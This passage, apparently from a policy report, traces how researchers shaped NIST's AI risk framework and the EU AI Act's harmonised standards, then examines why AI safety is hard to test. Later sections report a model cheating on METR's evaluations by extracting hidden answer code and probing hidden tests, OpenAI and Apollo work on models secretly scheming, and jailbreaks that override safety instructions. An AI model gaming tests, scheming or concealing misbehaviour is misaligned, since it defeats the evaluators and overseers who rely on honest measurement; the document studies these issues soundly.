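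The clearest signs of the researchers' influence are small changes in wording. NIST had written that organisations "will want to" identify and track emerging risks. UC Berkeley suggested saying instead that organisations' risk management efforts "will be enhanced by" doing so, and NIST used this phrase in version 1.0. NIST also added "abuse or misuse" to a sentence on security, much as the researchers had proposed. Another commenter could have suggested the same changes, but this seems unlikely for "will be enhanced by".

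A more important edit of this kind concerned testing before release. In the second draft, NIST asked companies to show that a "deployed product" was safe. The Berkeley researchers pointed out that a company could take this to mean it didn't need to test a product before release. In the final text, NIST refers to the system "to be deployed".

The researchers asked NIST to add two things to the steps in which a company examines its system: other beneficial uses and misuse. NIST added only the beneficial uses, so a company that works through the core may not be prompted to look for misuse unless it also reads the passage on security or the Playbook. The general wording on negative impacts could include misuse, so a careful company would probably consider it anyway.

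Of the researchers' concerns, alignment had the least influence on NIST's text. NIST wrote that responsible practices can help align decisions about AI with "intended aim and values", but it meant the decisions people make when they design and use a system. GovAI and the Federation were worried about the goals of the system itself.

It is harder to say who was responsible for the advice to stop when catastrophic risks are present. NIST introduced it in August 2022, after GovAI had complained about the missing passage and Barrett and colleagues had published their paper, so they may have influenced NIST. But other groups had also asked for attention to catastrophic risk, and NIST's first draft already advised developers to consider not building a dangerous system. The researchers' letter of September 2022 can't have prompted the sentence, since it asked NIST to keep it. At most, the letter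 helped persuade NIST to do so.

NIST's draft Playbook cited the paper by Barrett and colleagues as a reference for estimating the likelihood and magnitude of harm, but its explanation of that step mentioned only likelihood. The paper's main contribution to the step was its impact scale, which rates magnitude. The UC Berkeley researchers thanked NIST for the citation and asked it to add the words "and magnitude" to the explanation.

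The researchers also wanted NIST to cite the paper under three other subcategories and copy long passages into the Playbook. Adding a citation takes NIST almost no effort, but companies can easily overlook it. If NIST had copied the scale, everyone who opened that page would have seen the warning signs for catastrophe. Using them would still have been optional, because NIST describes the Playbook as "neither a checklist nor set of steps to be followed in its entirety" and lets organisations use as many or as few of its suggestions as they like. NIST plans to update the Playbook after it has revised the framework.

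## How did Europe plan to turn a draft law into specifications?

Companies could ignore anything researchers persuaded NIST to write, but the European Commission wanted binding rules. On 21 April 2021 it proposed the AI Act, a law for anyone who sells certain AI systems in the European Union. The Commission wrote the requirements in general terms and left the technical detail to harmonised standards. The plan depended on standards committees finishing their work before the law took effect, but they didn't finish in time.

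### Broad requirements and detailed standards

The proposal placed most duties on "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's web page *AI Act* gives examples such as software that sorts CVs, scores exams or helps decide who gets a loan, as well as AI safety components in products such as surgical robots. Articles 9 to 15 covered risk management, data, technical documentation, logs, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Article 17 required the provider, the company that puts the system on the market under its own name, to run a quality management system. Such a system is a set of documented procedures for making sure that the provider's products comply.

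These articles mostly state goals. For instance, CV-sorting software would need an "appropriate" level of accuracy, but the law doesn't specify whether wrongly rejecting one good applicant in 20 is acceptable.

As Ho-Dac explains in *Considering Fundamental Rights in the European Standardisation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), each harmonised standard had to state exactly which requirements it covered, and the presumption of conformity applied only to those requirements.

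Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius argued in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) that standardisation was "arguably where the real rule-making" would occur. They pointed out that companies often can't realistically apply essential requirements directly, so they need harmonised standards as a reference point. But the European committee that later wrote the first of these standards stated in a draft that assessors can work with the legal requirements even without harmonised standards. Each view seems right for some requirements. Without a standard, an inspector could still see whether a system keeps logs, but would struggle to judge whether it is robust enough.

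### The two draft requests of 2022

The Commission starts the drafting of harmonised standards by sending the European standards organisations a formal request, which they may decline. It issued a first draft of its AI request on 20 May 2022, while the Parliament and national governments were still negotiating the law. According to a CEN-CENELEC notice, the aim was to have standards ready when the law began to apply, then expected around the turn of 2025. CEN and CENELEC set up a group to respond, and it received so many comments that it scheduled three extra meetings that June.

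Harmonised standards support a law, and there was no law yet. In *Standardization request in support of safe & trustworthy artificial intelligence*, Frost (2022) wrote for ETSI that the Commission did not expect harmonised standards at this stage, but that the work could contribute to them later.

The May draft was addressed to CEN, CENELEC and ETSI, as Table.Media's *AI* (2022) reported. In the second version, the European Commission's *Draft standardisation request to the European Standardisation Organisations* (2022) of 5 December, the Commission addressed only CEN and CENELEC and told them to consult ETSI. It wanted standards or similar documents on ten subjects by 31 January 2025:

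- risk management
- the governance and quality of datasets
- record keeping through automatic logs
- transparency and information for users
- human oversight
- accuracy
- robustness
- cybersecurity
- quality management for providers, including monitoring after sale
- conformity assessment

The Commission asked for "objectively verifiable criteria" and methods for checking them, but its own descriptions were often nearly as general as the law. On robustness, for example, the committee had to consider errors, faults and the feedback loops that can arise when a system keeps learning after it is sold, but the Commission did not suggest how to measure any of these.

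It was most specific about systems that identify people from a distance, such as face recognition in a railway station. Oversight measures for these systems had to include a rule that nobody acts on a match until at least two people have separately confirmed it. An auditor can easily check that this rule exists, but two hurried officers may still confirm a wrong match.

The standards also had to reflect the "state of the art", which the Commission defined as accepted good practice and not necessarily the latest experimental research. That definition is sensible for a law with penalties, but it largely excluded the unproven methods that researchers hoped would keep very capable systems under control.

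iTeh Standards' *M/593* dates the final request to 22 May 2023. By then the Commission had moved the deadline to April 2025.

### How a draft reaches the Official Journal

CEN and CENELEC gave the work to their Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), whose secretariat is at Danish Standards. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) reports over 1,000 contributing experts in five working groups and the national standards bodies. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called for more openness about this work.

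The committee's drafts go through much the same stages as drafts at ISO and IEC, including a public enquiry and a final vote by the national standards bodies. During the enquiry, these bodies collect comments in their own countries. For example, the German body, DIN (2026), published the quality-management draft in German and English and took comments until 20 April 2026.

After CEN and CENELEC publish a standard, the Commission has to approve it before citing it in the Official Journal, and the presumption of conformity begins only with that citation. Until then, a company can buy and follow the standard without getting this legal protection.

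EN 18286, the standard for Article 17, was the first AI Act standard to complete all these steps. In what follows, the enquiry dates come from iTeh Standards' *prEN 18286* (2026), the vote dates from its *Artificial intelligence* (2026), and the adoption and citation dates from Digital Policy Alert.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 22 May 2023 | The Commission makes its request |
| 30 October 2025 | The public enquiry opens |
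| 11 June 2026 | The formal vote closes |
| 12 July 2026 | CEN and CENELEC adopt the standard |
| 14 October 2026 | The standard takes legal effect after its citation in the Official Journal |

Drafting took most of the time. The enquiry opened 29 months after the request, and the steps from the enquiry to the citation took less than a year.

### What EN 18286 requires of a provider

CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents the standard as part of a broader set for organisations that provide AI systems in any sector. In EN 18286, quality means compliance with the law, whereas in ISO 9001 it includes meeting customers' expectations. Hiring software that recruiters like would therefore still be of poor quality under EN 18286 if it discriminated illegally.

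The enquiry draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), contains the detailed requirements, though some may have changed before the final vote. Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants using a language model rented from another firm.

The company first writes a compliance strategy. For each legal requirement, it can follow a harmonised standard, "common specifications" adopted by the Commission as an alternative, some other standard, or its own solution. It must justify either of the last two choices with objective evidence that it meets the requirement. Top management assigns responsibilities, and one specific role must be accountable for overseeing risk management and approving the safeguards.

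Next, the company turns its legal duties into features that designers can build and testers can check. "Do not discriminate" might become a rule that changing only the name on a CV must not move an applicant more than one place in the ranking. Test plans must include numerical limits or other verifiable criteria for an acceptable result. They must also cover misuse that the company can reasonably foresee, such as a recruiter rejecting everyone outside the top ten without reading their applications. The company must finish validating the system before putting it on sale.

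The rented model counts as an external supply, so the company must set criteria for choosing the supplier, verify what it receives and keep the model under its own quality system. This could be difficult if the owner changes the model without notice or refuses to explain how it was trained.

After the launch, the company tracks versions, reviews changes, monitors how the software performs and reports serious incidents. Serious incidents include deaths, breaches of fundamental-rights law, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. If the product turns out to break the rules, the company corrects, withdraws, disables or recalls it and informs the relevant authorities and customers.

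ISO/IEC 42001 largely lets a company choose its own safety criteria. The draft of EN 18286 is stricter because a provider's limits must satisfy the AI Act. But the draft contains no figures either, so the company and a regulator could still disagree about whether one place in the ranking is a reasonable limit.

The draft is also weak on consulting the people affected. It says providers "should consider" doing so, but in a standard "should" marks a recommendation, not a requirement. One of its examples says consulting workers about recruitment systems is "essential", yet an auditor could not fail a company for skipping this.

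*Horizon Scanner* (2026), from the Irish law firm Arthur Cox, confirms that following EN 18286 gives a presumption of conformity with Article 17. That presumption does not extend to Articles 9 to 15, so the company would have to show separately that its software is accurate, robust and properly supervised.

### Risk management, robustness and human oversight

The other standards in the request were all still in development in October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note that is kept up to date. A provider could therefore get legal certainty about its procedures but not about the resulting product.

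The future standard on risk management, prEN 18228, is the most important of these, because the draft of EN 18286 refers to it as a way to meet the duty to manage risk. As quoted by CEN-CENELEC, prEN 18228 defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm, whereas ISO 31000 defines it in terms of an organisation's own objectives. Harm covers damage to people's health, fundamental rights, property and the environment. The severity of harm to rights depends on factors such as how many people are affected, whether the harm can be reversed, and whether the victims are children.

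Under this definition, an unfair rejection by the recruitment company counts as harm even if the applicant never complains and the company loses nothing. The definition does not specify how many unfair rejections are too many, which is harder to decide.

On robustness, the committee had to choose between a few general requirements and many specific ones. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) reports that the Commission's Joint Research Centre wanted a small number of requirements for all sectors, with sector-specific additions only when strictly necessary. The paper favours standards that take more account of context, which seems necessary for practical testing. A CV ranker has to cope with odd page layouts and translated job titles, while a system that controls traffic lights has to cope with fog and broken sensors. A requirement general enough to cover both would probably do little more than require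 that a system be robust.

The Commission's 2022 draft divided human oversight into measures that the provider builds into the system and measures that the user carries out. Together, these had to let people understand, monitor and interpret the system and intervene when necessary. Without a cited standard, each provider must decide what this involves. The recruitment company might show the reasons for each ranking and let recruiters overrule it, but it can't be sure a regulator would consider this enough.

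### Warnings about missing standards

In January 2022, Larsen (2022), in *Harmonizing Artificial Intelligence*, summarised a paper by McFadden, Jones, Taylor and Osborn of Oxford Information Labs. Many AI standards were still at an early stage, and few details had emerged of how the EU intended to use them to govern AI. The paper warned that standards take a long time to write, and that more time passes after the committee finishes its work before a standard is cited. A year later, the Schwartz Reisman Institute's report pointed to the same gap.

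In its December 2022 draft, the European Commission noted that CEN and CENELEC could adopt ISO and IEC standards under existing cooperation agreements if they adapted them to EU law. This was a reasonable hope, since a draft of ISO/IEC 42001 was already open for public comment. But the Oxford paper had warned against relying too heavily on international standards, because they were not guaranteed to respect European rights and values. The EU could move fastest by copying international texts, but rewriting them to protect rights would take time.

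The committee reused international standards for vocabulary and for parts of the management routine. The draft of EN 18286 takes its definitions of terms such as "machine learning model" and "training" from ISO/IEC 22989 and adapts several clauses from ISO/IEC 42001.

Europe could not adopt ISO/IEC 42001 as a whole. Adam Leon Smith writes in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that the Commission's AI Office, which helps enforce the Act, indicated in May 2024 that the standard was not fully aligned with the final law. The British standards body BSI (2026) later found that both ISO 9001 and ISO/IEC 42001 omit Article 17's requirements for a legal compliance strategy, the reporting of serious incidents, and communication with authorities. ISO/IEC 42001 includes controls on data, but companies can choose which ones to apply, whereas the Act makes data management compulsory.

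Other expectations of reuse had not come true either. *Navigating the EU AI Act* (2025) listed ISO/IEC 23053, which describes machine-learning systems, among the published standards likely to become harmonised. As of October 2026, EN 18286 was still the only harmonised standard.

The warning about time was therefore correct, but the paper overemphasized the wait for citation, at least for EN 18286. That wait lasted about three months, compared with more than two years of drafting.

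The Commission's timetable was also unrealistic. International standards typically take about three years, but the 2023 request allowed less than two for ten subjects, while the law was still changing. The Commission had based that request on the 2021 proposal, so it had to issue a new one after legislators adopted the Act in June 2024. According to the Parliament's research note, the updated request came in June 2025, after the committee had missed the April deadline. The committee also missed the new deadline of August 2025, and the enquiry on EN 18286 did not open until two months later.

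Starting before the law was final probably saved time overall, since the proposal and the final Act covered mostly the same subjects. But the committee had to work from a legal text that was still changing, and the Commission took about a year after the Act's adoption to update its instructions.

### The 2026 postponement

The EU responded by delaying the law. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July, entered into force on 27 July, six days before the main duties for high-risk systems would have begun.

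| Kind of high-risk system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

In the regulation's explanatory text, the legislators blame the delay partly on the late arrival of standards, common specifications and other guidance. They also say member states were slow to set up the authorities and assessment arrangements that the law needs. Late standards were thus a major reason for the delay, but even with all ten subjects finished, a manufacturer in some countries might have had no authority to deal with.

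The postponement also suggests that harmonised standards are less voluntary in practice than on paper. Providers were free to comply by other means, so the law could in theory have applied on time. But the legislators concluded that applying it without supporting documents would cost companies too much and could lead countries to interpret it differently. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius had been right about how important standards would be.

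The delay also reduces safety, because a high-risk product already on the market when the duties begin can generally stay there without meeting them, as long as its design doesn't change significantly. A recruitment tool launched in November 2027 could therefore be exempt, whereas under the original dates it would have had to comply from its first day on sale.

Some other changes affect the standards directly:

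- All small and medium-sized companies may now meet the quality-management duty in a simplified way, which was previously open only to the very smallest. EN 18286 may matter less to them as a result.
- AI-enabled machinery moves to the EU's separate machinery law. The Commission has to write equivalent requirements there, and manufacturers may use the AI Act's harmonised standards until machinery has its own.
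- The Commission must request further standards for companies that have to comply with the AI Act and a product-safety law at the same time.

The new dates are fixed, so the duties will apply even if the remaining standards are late again. The regulation requires the Commission to have supporting measures ready in time. If the risk management standard takes as long as EN 18286 did to go from enquiry to citation, its enquiry would have to begin by about the end of 2026 for companies to have the standard by December 2027. Even then, they would have little time to put it into practice.

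### Why the standards covered products and not general-purpose models

The Commission built its 2021 proposal on EU product-safety law, in which a manufacturer states what a product is for and then shows that it is safe for that purpose. Under the proposal, an AI system's risk level therefore depended mainly on its use. The same language model might fall under the strict rules when a company used it to rank job applicants, but not when the company used it to suggest recipes.

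This approach made the committee's task more manageable, because experts can discuss which errors matter in recruitment and who suffers from them, but can't do that for every possible use of a general-purpose model. EU product law also had established rules for inspectors, recalls and conformity assessment, and nothing comparable existed for models themselves.

The Commission issued its second draft request five days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, but the draft still followed the 2021 proposal. It asked for standards that addressed risks common to high-risk systems "in view of their intended purpose". During the negotiations, the Council and Parliament added a chapter on general-purpose models, with duties that depend on what a model can do. According to the Parliament's research note, the Commission had still not requested any standards for these models by October 2026 and referred developers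 to a code of practice, which gives no presumption of conformity.

The standards can affect general-purpose models indirectly. A recruitment company that follows EN 18286 has to check the model it rents, and its supplier may have to answer questions about accuracy or security to keep the contract. But because those questions concern recruitment, the company has no reason to ask whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon, or whether its developer could still shut it down if it misbehaved.

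## Why is an AI safety concern hard to write as a testable requirement?

The draft of EN 18286 requires providers to set numerical limits for their tests but supplies none. Engineers who build shutdown systems for chemical plants have had such limits since the late 1990s. IEC 61508 sets maximum rates of dangerous failure for these systems, and a short calculation gives the amount of testing needed to show that a system stays below them. The calculation relies on assumptions that are reasonable for a relief valve but fail for a general-purpose AI model.

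### Failure rates in IEC 61508

IEC 61508 measures dangerous failures in two ways. A relief valve on a chemical reactor may have to open only once in several years, so engineers measure the chance that it fails when needed. The guard on a factory press works all day, so they count its failures per hour. A manual from Pepperl+Fuchs, which makes industrial sensors, puts the dividing line between the two measures at one demand a year.

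| Integrity level | Dangerous failures per demand | Dangerous failures per hour | Failure-free hours needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fewer than 1 in 10 | Fewer than 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
| 2 | Fewer than 1 in 100 | Fewer than 1 in 1 million | 3 million |
| 3 | Fewer than 1 in 1,000 | Fewer than 1 in 10 million | 30 million |
| 4 | Fewer than 1 in 10,000 | Fewer than 1 in 100 million | 300 million |

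*Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) gives the hours in the last column. To derive them, suppose that a system fails with probability p in each independent trial. The chance of n trials without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance is 5%, so (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, p is approximately 3/n when p is small.

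Level 3 allows fewer than one dangerous failure in 10 million hours. If each hour counts as a trial, a tester needs 30 million hours (3 × 10 million) without a failure. Running day and night, one machine would take about 3,400 years and a thousand machines about three and a half years. A single failure would raise the required total to about 47 million hours.

Testing can verify modest reliability targets. Thomas (2020), in *What do we know about software reliability?*, calculates that about 200 days of testing can show, with 99% confidence, that software fails no more than once in 1,000 hours. But after any change to the software, the testers have to start again unless they can prove that the change doesn't affect reliability.

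Testing whether a system meets the strictest reliability targets is infeasible. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, considers a system that may fail only once in a billion ten-hour flights. Even with 10,000 copies being tested at once, the first failure would take an average of 114 years to appear.

They also checked whether testers could save time by fixing bugs and extrapolating from the improvement. One experimental program failed on 98% of inputs after the first fix and on less than 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Developers who repair a chatbot after each successful attack may face a similar problem, since the easy attacks turn up first and a long period without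 a new one is weak evidence that no rare ones remain.

Testing every possible input would avoid the need for statistics, but it is feasible only for tiny programs. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014) estimates that a modest 32-core computer could do this within a day for software that takes three 8-bit numbers and three yes-or-no settings. Those inputs total 27 bits, less than four characters of ordinary text.

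### Test conditions and real use

The 3/n rule holds only if the inputs in the test follow the same distribution as the inputs in later use. Ladkin and Littlewood insist that a similar distribution is not good enough. Some industrial software stops doing its normal job when a particular combination of inputs switches it into maintenance mode. The supplier's records won't include that combination, because customers aren't supposed to enter it. If it occasionally occurs in a new factory, the software will fail there despite millions of hours without failure elsewhere.

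Conditions can also matter in ways that nobody suspects. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a developer who assured assessors that its software didn't depend on satellite navigation signals. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the software soon stopped working properly.

Consider a chatbot that gives medical advice. Its developer wants to show that fewer than one answer in 100,000 is dangerous, so it needs 300,000 test answers without a dangerous one. A large company could afford that. The result would still depend on several conditions that are hard to meet:

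- Nobody is trying to make the chatbot fail. An attacker doesn't draw questions at random but searches for one that works. If someone finds a wording that makes the chatbot ignore its safety instructions and posts it online, thousands of people can use it the next day. The failure rate on ordinary questions may still be one in 100,000.
- The world and the software stay the same. A new drug may come onto the market, or patients may start uploading photographs. The developer may also update the model, in which case the old results no longer count.
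- The developer knows what people will ask. This is plausible for a chatbot in one hospital department. A general-purpose model also writes software, translates contracts and helps with chemistry homework, so no single mix of test questions represents its use.
- The testers recognise every failure. A press either stops or it doesn't, but doctors may disagree about whether an answer is dangerous. Recognising failure is harder still if the concern is that a model hides what it is doing.

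A developer can deal with some of these problems by narrowing the claim. For example, it could limit the chatbot to questions about 50 common medicines and retest it after each update. The narrower claim is testable but covers only part of what people worry about.

A limit on the rate of dangerous answers is also hard to set because some answers could do far more harm than others. A chatbot that gives ten million answers a day would give 100 dangerous ones even if only one in 100,000 were dangerous. If most of those could harm one patient each, a regulator might accept the rate after comparing it with the errors of human doctors. But the average rate would be the wrong thing to regulate if one of those answers could help someone start an epidemic.

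### What a robustness proof covers

Engineers can sometimes replace statistics with a mathematical proof. The best-known property they can prove about neural networks is local robustness, which means that small changes to a particular input don't change the network's classification.

Let f be a network that assigns each picture x to a class, such as "stop sign", and let x₀ be one particular picture. The network is locally robust at x₀ within a distance ε if

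f(x) = f(x₀) for every x with ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε.

The double bars stand for a chosen measure of distance. A common choice is the largest change to any single pixel, so ε = 0.1 allows each pixel to become up to 0.1 brighter or darker on a scale from 0 to 1.

A toy network that takes two pixels as input shows how a proof works. Suppose it reports a stop sign whenever the first pixel is brighter than the second by more than 0.2. In the original picture the values are 0.8 and 0.3, a difference of 0.5. If each pixel may change by 0.1, the worst case is 0.7 and 0.4. The difference is still 0.3, so the answer stays the same for all of the infinitely many pictures in the range. If each pixel may change by 0.2, the worst case is 0.6 and 0.5, and the attempted proof finds a counterexample because the network no longer reports a stop sign.

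Software can carry the lowest and highest possible values through every layer of a real network. This is fast, but the limits become looser at each layer because the software assumes that all the intermediate values can be at their worst at once. It may therefore fail to prove that a robust network is robust. Other software searches for an exact answer, which can take far too long for a large network.

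Methods like those in ISO/IEC 24029-2 can thus give a stronger guarantee than any number of tests, but only for slight changes to chosen pictures. Local robustness also does not mean that the answer is right. If the network mistakes the original stop sign for a speed limit sign, the proof shows that it will make the same mistake on all the slightly altered versions.

For a language model, the size of a change to the input is a poor guide to whether the change is harmless, since adding "not" to a sentence may reverse its meaning. A tester could list acceptable synonyms and try to prove that the model refuses a dangerous request under every substitution. But an attacker could still split the request into ten innocent-looking questions, which the list wouldn't cover.

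Robustness also does little to prevent misuse. A vaccine researcher and a terrorist may type the same question about a virus, and a perfectly robust model would give both the same helpful answer. The danger comes from what the terrorist does with the answer, which isn't part of the input.

### Requirements on process

When standards writers can't specify a result, they usually specify how people must work, as functional safety engineers already do for software. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, part 7 of IEC 61508 recognises that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate by testing. The standard gives each safety function a level with a failure rate attached. It recommends software development methods for each level, but doesn't require anyone to show that the software meets the rate.

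Ladkin and Littlewood find this odd. They point out that a safety function can't reach its target unless its software does, and they knew of very few cases in which engineers had adequately shown assessors that the software did. So even the field that AI standards writers might want to imitate often relies on good practice, even where its tables give numbers.

Carmakers' functional safety standard, ISO 26262, similarly sets no quantitative safety targets, although following it implies an accepted level of risk, as the safety engineer Edith Holland explains in BSI's *Safety as Standard* (2020).

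ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, comes closer to a requirement on results. For each known hazardous scenario, the manufacturer sets a limit, such as a maximum number of incidents per operating hour, and tests against it. Some scenarios remain unknown, so the manufacturer has to keep watching for them after the cars are on the road.

An AI company can follow a process requirement before anyone knows how to measure the risk. But the paperwork, such as an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, can be the same whether the company did the work well or poorly.

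A committee could make the process stricter, say by requiring 500 hours of red teaming by people trained in chemistry, but the arithmetic from functional safety would still apply. If the team finds no way to extract dangerous instructions in that time, and we generously treat each hour as an independent trial, the upper bound on the success rate is 3/500 per hour, or one success in about 167 hours of similar effort. A determined group of attackers could easily spend that long.

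Barrett and colleagues accepted process requirements for their first guidance and postponed measures of objective specification, generality and recursive improvement. That was a reasonable compromise in 2022, as long as nobody treated a record of the process as evidence that the model was safe.

### Safety cases and UL 4600

A safety case gives the developer more freedom but also more work. The developer states a claim, breaks it into smaller claims and supplies evidence for each. For a driverless shuttle on a university campus, the main claim might be that the shuttle is acceptably safe below 20 kilometres an hour on a fixed route. Supporting claims could be that it detects pedestrians in the dark, that it stops if a camera fails, and that a remote operator notices when it is stuck. Test results might support the claim about camera failure, while a study of operators at work might support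 the claim about the remote operator.

UL 4600, which requires such an argument, suits new technology because developers can use whatever evidence fits their design. *Standardisation Considerations for Autonomous Train Control*, by researchers in Denmark, France and Germany, explored this in a 2022 thought experiment, without a real certifier or train. Existing railway standards offered no basis for certifying some of the AI that driverless trains would need, so the researchers designed a train controller and evaluated it under UL 4600. They concluded that freight and metro trains with this design could be certified.

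A train operator knows the track and can define stopping as the safe response in most situations, but a language model's developer would have to make a safety claim that covers millions of users with different aims. The developer could argue that the model lacks a dangerous ability, that safeguards prevent people from using that ability, or that any damage would be limited. Each argument needs different evidence, and a new jailbreak could quickly undermine the argument about safeguards.

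Developers also have to state how much risk remains. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* compares this with nuclear power, where the risk of a radiological spill never falls to zero and regulators, operators and others have to decide how much to tolerate. Its AI example is work by OpenAI and Apollo Research on scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims. A training method reduced the rate of scheming in tests from over 10% to under 1%. The paper treats this as an implicit argument that the developer has reduced the risk and may accept what remains.

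The reduction is useful evidence, but the remaining 1% is hard to interpret. The rate in ordinary use could be much lower if the tests deliberately tempted the model to scheme, or higher if the model behaved well because it recognised the tests. A safety case would have to address both possibilities, and an assessor would have to judge whether it did so convincingly.

Assessments of safety cases are therefore much less comparable than people expect from a standard. A helmet drop test should give nearly the same number whoever runs it, but two assessors may disagree about the same safety case, especially if the developer understands the system far better than they do. The developer also chooses which evidence to present, so the assessors need enough time and access to look for what is missing.

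### When a committee can't find a test

Karnofsky (2023), in *Seeking (Paid) Case Studies on Standards*, suggested that AI standards could require a developer to test a model for a dangerous ability by a named method and, if the model had it, hold the model back until certain safeguards were in place. Stronger signs of danger would trigger stricter safeguards. He expected these audits to need creativity and perhaps an adversarial attitude, because it takes skill to find out what a model can do.

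In the discussion below the post, one commenter objected that nobody really knows how to verify that a sufficiently powerful system is safe, and that experts disagree about what evidence would be enough. Koen Holtman, a member of the European committee writing the AI Act standards, replied that this is less of an obstacle than it seems. He said that if the experts can't agree on an evidence-based way to verify a kind of system, the standard will give that kind of system no way to comply. He wrote that the committee will usually agree on this quickly when a technology is known to make a system "radioactively unpredictable".

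Standards writers can write something useful before AI safety is solved, because a regulator can act on the technical finding that no adequate test is known. There is a precedent in IEC 61508, which advised against AI above the lowest integrity level and so kept machine learning out of many safety functions. Another participant in the discussion, who had worked on medical robotics, reported that many companies avoided machine learning because medical standards contained little about it. They used older algorithms or left the surgeon in control.

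How well this works depends on how the law treats a finding that no test exists. Holtman noted that the AI Act leaves companies other legal options if they can't comply with the standards, though he said these don't let them escape expert scrutiny. Legislators may also postpone the duties, as they did in 2026 when most of the European standards were late, and let companies keep selling. That episode suggests that a gap in the standards won't necessarily keep a product off the market, although late standards aren't the same as a finding that no test exists.

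Committee members who can't agree on a test may still end their disagreement by requiring "appropriate" testing. That wording gives an unpredictable system a way to comply. Holtman wrote that his clearest cases are the easy ones, and the dispute over today's models is partly about whether they are easy cases too.

*AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (2020) takes a longer-term view, predicting that groups such as aircraft engineers and doctors will each decide whether and how to use very advanced AI. These groups already have their own written and unwritten rules for deciding what is safe enough. The paper also suggests that research will probably never make all the remaining risks easy to handle. Leaving these decisions to each group seems sensible for an AI system inside an aircraft, but no existing profession is responsible for a chatbot that anyone can use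 for anything.

### Measurement by 2026

The kind of rule Karnofsky described needs a reliable measure of what a model can do. Testers had far better tools for this in 2026 than in 2022. One of the best known is METR's "time horizon". METR gives a model software tasks, records how long skilled people need for each, and estimates the task length at which the model succeeds half the time.

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer, and in others it used its intermediate submissions to expose hidden tests. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored these attempts.

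| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* compared them to readings from a faulty bathroom scale that shows 130 pounds for someone barefoot and over 3,000 for the same person in boots.

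If a standard required extra safeguards for any model with a time horizon above 50 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would be exempt under METR's usual method and covered under either alternative. A committee could prescribe one scoring rule so that laboratories reported comparable figures, but that wouldn't make the figures a good measure of ability. When cheating counts as failure, a model appears less capable the more often it breaks into the test environment.

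METR still judged that the model could not fully automate AI research and did not meet OpenAI's critical threshold for self-improvement. It relied on other test scores, which OpenAI had shared, and on the long-term trend in AI abilities. This was closer to a safety case than to a measurement, because METR had to weigh several pieces of imperfect evidence together.

The evaluation also shows why a standard that capped the number of observed incidents could backfire, since a model that hides its misbehaviour would pass. METR found it reassuring that the model's cheating and concealment were fairly obvious, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If a later model showed much less of this behaviour, METR could become more worried, because the model might have learned to avoid detection. METR argues that evaluators need deep access to the developer's internal systems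 to tell an honest model from one that hides its misbehaviour, and a traditional test before release doesn't give them that access.

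## Who wrote the standards, and who was left out?

In 2022, members of standards committees had few accepted tests for AI safety, so their standards depended heavily on their own judgement. Company employees and consultants were prominent on these committees, alongside staff of national standards bodies, academics and civil servants. Few members came from consumer groups, trade unions or human rights organisations, and very few worked on catastrophic risk.

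### Members of the European committee

No official count exists for 2022 or any later year. CEN and CENELEC publish no list of participants, and the European Commission wrote in February 2026 that it had no official statistics. The committee's internal website shows which national standards body appointed each expert but not the expert's employer.

In *Bias baked in* (2025), the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory used LinkedIn profiles and other public material to identify 143 people who said they took part in JTC 21, the European committee on AI.

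| Members' background | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Everyone else | 29 | 20% |

More than half of the corporate members worked for European companies, most of which had only one person on the committee. Microsoft, IBM and Huawei had four each.

These figures are a rough guide at best. The committee reportedly had over 1,000 contributing experts by 2026, and those who advertise their committee work online may not be typical. Consultants, for instance, have more reason to advertise it than civil servants.

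The committee's own task group on inclusiveness surveyed members in March 2025 and got nearly the opposite result. According to the Commission, civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts. The two results may differ mainly in how they treat consultants. Corporate Europe Observatory counted them with the corporations and got a combined share of 55%. If it had counted them as independents, 62% of the same 143 people would have come from outside the corporations.

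It is hard to say which treatment is right because consultants don't have to disclose their clients. Two months before the questionnaire, the European Commission (2025) acknowledged in written answers to the campaign group that industry was still in the majority.

Even fewer of the participants were researchers who worried about advanced AI. In 2022 O'Keefe and colleagues knew of several who had helped to write standards, but suspected that their views were underrepresented. The Commission later named civil-society groups that were active in JTC 21. They included 5Rights, which campaigns for children, and Equinet, a network of equality bodies, but neither specialises in catastrophic risk.

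### Fees, time and travel

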